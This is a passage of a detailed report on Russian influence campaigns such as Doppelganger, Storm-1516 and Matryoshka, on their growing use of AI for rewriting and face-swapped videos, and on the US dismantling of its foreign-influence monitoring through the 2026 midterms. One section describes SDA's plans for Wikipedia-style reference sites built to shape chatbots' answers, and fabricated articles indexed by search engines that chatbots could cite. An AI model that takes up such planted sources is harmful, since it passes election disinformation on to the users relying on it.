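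Before the FBI seized SDA's copied sites, SDA had already started to rely on them less, at least in Europe, because of Meta's moderation. In 2024 an anonymous source leaked thousands of SDA's files to Delfi Estonia and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) compared these files with more than 8,000 Facebook advertisements. In notes from June 2024, SDA's staff complained that they could no longer run political advertisements in Germany, though "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed replacing links to copied sites with images that had no links.

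The leaked files also show that the earlier sanctions had achieved little. SDA's artists drew a cartoon on 2 April 2024, two weeks after the United States sanctioned the company, and Meta was showing it to French users the next day. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that Meta received about $138,000 for Doppelganger advertisements in four EU countries between the US sanctions and October 2024. The figure is approximate because they assumed that 2022 advertising prices still applied, but the matching cartoons are strong evidence that the advertisements continued.

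On X, the operators relied on disposable accounts. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) counted 10,066 posts with four captioned images and no link, a format much as SDA's staff had discussed. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 9,184 accounts published these posts, barely more than one each. X had suspended 95% of the accounts by 21 February, and the researchers found no post of this type with notable engagement from real users. Other accounts still posted links to copies of real sites, including the German newspaper *Welt* and the Israeli site Walla.

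The campaign was still targeting American voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), the security company Alethea identified more than 50 fake personas on X that began posting on 7 October, and more than 1,000 other accounts that reposted them an estimated 150,000 times in three days. By 10 October, X had removed about three-quarters of those reposts by suspending accounts, and the posts drew little authentic engagement. Many of the posts told Americans that Democrats had turned against Israel. The links led to copies of one Israeli and two French outlets. Alethea reports no copy of an American newspaper in this wave, possibly because of the seizures or simply because the subject had changed.

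The seizures took particular sites offline and the affidavit made SDA's plans public, but neither stopped the campaign, because domains cost a few dollars and the people running it were out of reach in Russia. SDA could even tell its clients that being exposed was a success. One of its internal papers collects 15 foreign reports on Doppelganger as proof that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Because SDA was a contractor describing its own work, its claims of influence should carry little weight without evidence from the audience.

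SDA has since planned Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to shape chatbots' answers. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes these plans, found among 73 leaked files, the latest from April 2026. The copied sites of 2024 were mostly invisible to search engines, but by October 2026, according to Alethea, Google had indexed Doppelganger's fabricated articles, and chatbots could end up citing them in answers about the election.

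## Later operations and the closing of the center, October 2024 to 2026

In the last weeks before the 2024 election, the intelligence agencies began attributing individual pieces of content to Russia, which they had not done in July. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) was still general, covering Russian efforts to help congressional candidates who opposed aid to Ukraine and predicting that foreign actors would question the results after the polls closed. Two weeks later, the agencies blamed Russian actors in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) for false claims that Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had broken the law earlier in his career. ODNI said analysts had found several signs of manipulation in the files, but did not say whether those signs pointed to AI or to ordinary editing.

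Two videos about voting also circulated. One appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. In the other, two supposed Haitian immigrants said they would vote at least twice for Kamala Harris in Georgia. ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributed both to Russia, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. Georgia's secretary of state said the Georgia video used actors and fake ID cards. PolitiFact reported that Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, thought the person in the Bucks County video had a West African accent. He too seems to have assumed that the video used a live performer.

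The day before the election, ODNI (2024) issued another statement with the FBI and CISA. The agencies said Russian actors had manufactured an interview about election fraud in Arizona and had posted an article accusing officials across the swing states of planning to cheat. They did not explain how the interview was made. In October ODNI had expected some Russian posts to be AI-generated, but officials did not identify AI as the method in any of these cases.

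### A hundred dollars a post

The Georgia video first appeared on AlphaFox78, a pro-Trump account on X with more than 650,000 followers. Its owner, a man in Massachusetts, admitted taking $100 to post it, CNN's Rosales and Murphy reported in *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a podcaster in Sydney who works for Russian state media and is registered in Australia as a foreign agent. Boikov had paid the man $100 about ten times before. "It started with memes, and it seemed innocent," the man said, but the requests later turned to the election.

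AlphaFox told CNN that he didn't know Boikov worked for Russian state media. If so, he was unwitting in the intelligence agencies' sense, although he knew Boikov was paying him. He also provided screenshots in which he appeared to ask Boikov whether the Georgia video was authentic. Boikov replied that "some big accounts have posted it". This was probably false, since NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no version earlier than AlphaFox's.

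A second source confirmed to Rosales and Murphy that Boikov had made several payments. They could not establish his place in the Russian network, and they do not trace his money to the Russian state, so the evidence of state funding is weaker than in the Tenet Media case. Boikov also paid far less than Tenet, whose fee for one of Tim Pool's videos would have paid for a thousand AlphaFox posts. CNN's article puts the Georgia post's views at more than 2.6 million in one place and more than half a million in another. Even at the lower figure, Boikov paid at most about 0.02 cents per view, excluding the cost of making the video, while Tenet's videos cost up to 61 cents per view.

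### How Storm-1516 launches a story

Linvill told PolitiFact that the operation behind the Georgia video had used the AlphaFox account before. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub first publicly identified the operation in December 2023, and Microsoft's threat analysts named it Storm-1516. Its operators invent a story, often with a staged video, and publish it somewhere that looks independent. Bots and larger accounts then repeat it to encourage ordinary users to share it.

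The stories start in different places. NewsGuard describes websites posing as news outlets, while Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues say in *Still marching on(line)*, a report on Moldova's elections, that the first posts come from pro-Russian influencers, anonymous "news" accounts and parody accounts. In both cases, a reader who traces a story back finds no obvious Russian source.

It is less certain who pays for the operation. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* says that Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, financed its servers and AI video tools. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the claim needs support from other sources. The article also says the network had help from John Mark Dougan, a former American law enforcement officer living in Moscow. In December 2025, the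 European Union sanctioned Dougan for running fake websites, and Russia gave him a medal. He told NewsGuard in February 2026, "Storm? Never heard of it," and denies any links to the Russian government.

Storm-1516 targeted American voters again before the November 2026 midterms. On 20 October, an X account less than two months old posted two videos falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen accounts Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large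 accounts had deleted their posts.

Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours. One of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X, and all three had previously spread stories that researchers attribute to Storm-1516. Payment is therefore plausible, but NPR does not report any payment for the Talarico posts, and nobody has made an admission like AlphaFox's.

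Tenet's commentators had agreed to appear, but a second video used an American's name and face without her consent. The video imitated a newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, and included photographs of Haya Akbik, who had interned for him several years earlier. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims it attributed to her were "completely made up", in a story MPR News published as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

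Linvill attributes the Brown and Talarico videos to Storm-1516 partly because accounts that shared them had also shared the group's earlier material. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because an account that shares such stories might get them from several sources.

Another Russian network, Matryoshka, relied more heavily on bots. From early September it spread AI-made videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Some clips reached 200,000 views in their first hour, then gained no more. They drew almost no likes or reposts, and Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the view counts. Nobody has shown the same for the Talarico videos, but the finding makes view counts on X a poor measure of how many people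 saw any Russian video.

### What AI changed

In September 2024, ODNI judged that AI sped up influence work but did not revolutionize it. The most detailed measurement since then is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that Clemson and the BBC exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* analyzed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November of that year. Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media.

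The researchers could date the switch because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. In one note, the model described an article as favoring "Republicans and Trump" and portraying Democrats negatively. Other notes contained scores for articles' importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to choose what to rewrite.

After DC Weekly adopted AI, it published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. This is a cautious comparison, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that. They concede that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones.

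The evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics and calculated its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article assigned to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and highest for an even mixture. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but the site as a whole may not have covered more of them. The change in emphasis is easier to interpret. A classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the increase remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

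Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newspaper. Only a little over a dozen fabrications mattered, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated that one, including members of Congress. AI made the filler articles easier to produce, but the study does not show that it made the important fabrications more successful. GPT-3 is also several generations behind the models available in 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what an operation could do now.

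NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the research company Graphika studied nine influence operations, including Russian and Chinese ones, and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI but were often bad at using it. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that one pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, emailed its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. Even a debunking would put the material in front of more people, which a campaign with a ready audience would hardly need.

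AI has changed video production more visibly. Storm-1516 still films real actors, according to Linvill, but now uses AI to give them someone else's face. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video but called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake". With a face swap, an operation can make a false accusation appear to come from a particular person, which it cannot do convincingly with an unknown actor alone.

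AI has also made it easier to enter the business. An investigator at Alethea said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that lower costs allowed "a lot more firms" to offer influence services. In September 2026, US officials told congressional staff that AI tools had led a wider range of groups, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, to run influence campaigns. This goes somewhat beyond the 2024 description of AI as an accelerant, since AI is now also bringing in new participants. The 2024 description of distribution still holds. The Talarico video spread after large existing accounts shared it, while Matryoshka's celebrity deepfakes got little besides fake views.

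### The case for closing the center

While these operations continued, the US government was dismantling the offices that had tracked them. By August 2025, CISA, the FBI and the State Department had each cut the staff who exchanged information about foreign influence with private companies, Axios reported. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, a partner of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, had closed earlier that year. On 20 August Tulsi Gabbard announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink ODNI by nearly half. The Foreign Malign Influence Center's core functions would go to the National Intelligence Council and ODNI's Mission Integration directorate.

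Gabbard's first argument was that the center duplicated other offices. ODNI said the council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans. The claim is plausible for analysis, since the center collected no intelligence and the council had written the assessment of the 2020 election. ODNI expected to save at least $7 million a year on the center, only about 1% of the more than $700 million it promised from the whole plan.

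Second, she argued that ODNI had been too preoccupied with elections since 2017. She traced this to what ODNI called a "manufactured" intelligence assessment that Putin had wanted to help Trump win in 2016. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), by contrast, James Lindsay still describes Russia's 2016 campaign as an effort to help Trump.

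ODNI's most serious charge was censorship. It said that the center and its predecessors had helped the previous administration suppress political opponents, and that it had found a "multi-year relationship" with social media companies. Its one specific example was from October 2020, when Twitter restricted a *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. According to ODNI, the Election Threats Executive had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story.

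This example does not support the charge well. Trump was president in October 2020, so it cannot show what the Biden administration did, and the center did not open until almost two years later. ODNI's fact sheet includes no emails or meeting notes and does not state that any official asked a company to remove the story. ODNI wrote only that the relationship "may have been used" against Americans. The contact is not really in dispute, because exchanging information with companies was part of the government's work against foreign influence. The disagreement is over whether officials were warning companies about foreign accounts or pressing them to restrict Americans, and ODNI published nothing that would settle it.

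Critics have focused on what the country lost. Lindsay argues that the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all built defenses against foreign influence, and that the second Trump administration has rolled back many of them. He wrote this after interviewing Jessica Brandt, who directed the center during the 2024 election. His point about the first Trump administration weakens the claim that this work was partisan, but it does not address the allegation about Twitter.

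### Warnings before the 2026 midterms

The agencies went on analyzing foreign influence after the announcement. Matishak (2026) reported in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* that they completed a classified review of the 2024 election in 2025. His sources said the agencies found that Russia ran the most significant influence campaign and sought to help Trump, but found no evidence that any country had successfully interfered. ODNI was supposed to declassify the review in 2025 but had not released a public version by late September 2026.

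A report to Congress on threats to the midterms was due in May 2026 and arrived around September. Officials told congressional staff they would write two more classified reports before the election but would give the public no more declassified information or warnings. In 2024 the agencies had sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. Gabbard's claim that the center was redundant therefore looks stronger for its analysis than for its public warnings, which no other office planned to continue.

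The administration did discuss foreign threats in public, but with a different emphasis. In a televised address in July, Trump accused China of illicitly acquiring 220 million US voter files. Matishak noted that such data is publicly accessible in all 50 states and that the documents the White House released showed no new weaknesses in election systems.

Much of what the public learned about the classified assessments of Russia came from leaks and from Democrats in Congress. *The New York Times* reported in September that the agencies had detected new Russian operations using AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). On 21 October Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees, described a newer assessment to reporters. They said that Russia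 was trying to damage Democrats and voters' confidence, that it opposed candidates of either party who supported Ukraine, and that no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026).

Himes and Warner had read the assessment, but they belong to the party that Russia was mainly attacking, and voters could not check their summary against a published text. ODNI's 2024 updates had not given much evidence either, but they had at least represented the view of all the agencies. Clemson, Graphika, Alethea and the volunteer-style tracking project Bot Blocker did most of the public identification of particular videos. CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Brown and Talarico videos.

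The channels for telling local election officials about foreign threats were also "at their weakest since the 2016 vote", CNN reported after interviewing nearly a dozen election security experts, according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Intelligence agencies were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but cuts to federal programs had made it harder to pass on what they found. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, likewise reported weaker cooperation with states and industry.

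Himes and Warner worried that Trump might use an isolated or invented piece of intelligence to dispute the results. They asked Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, and the CIA's director to be available on Election Day. Himes said he could respond to an unsupported claim by Trump about foreign interference by going on television to say that nobody had briefed him on anything of the kind.
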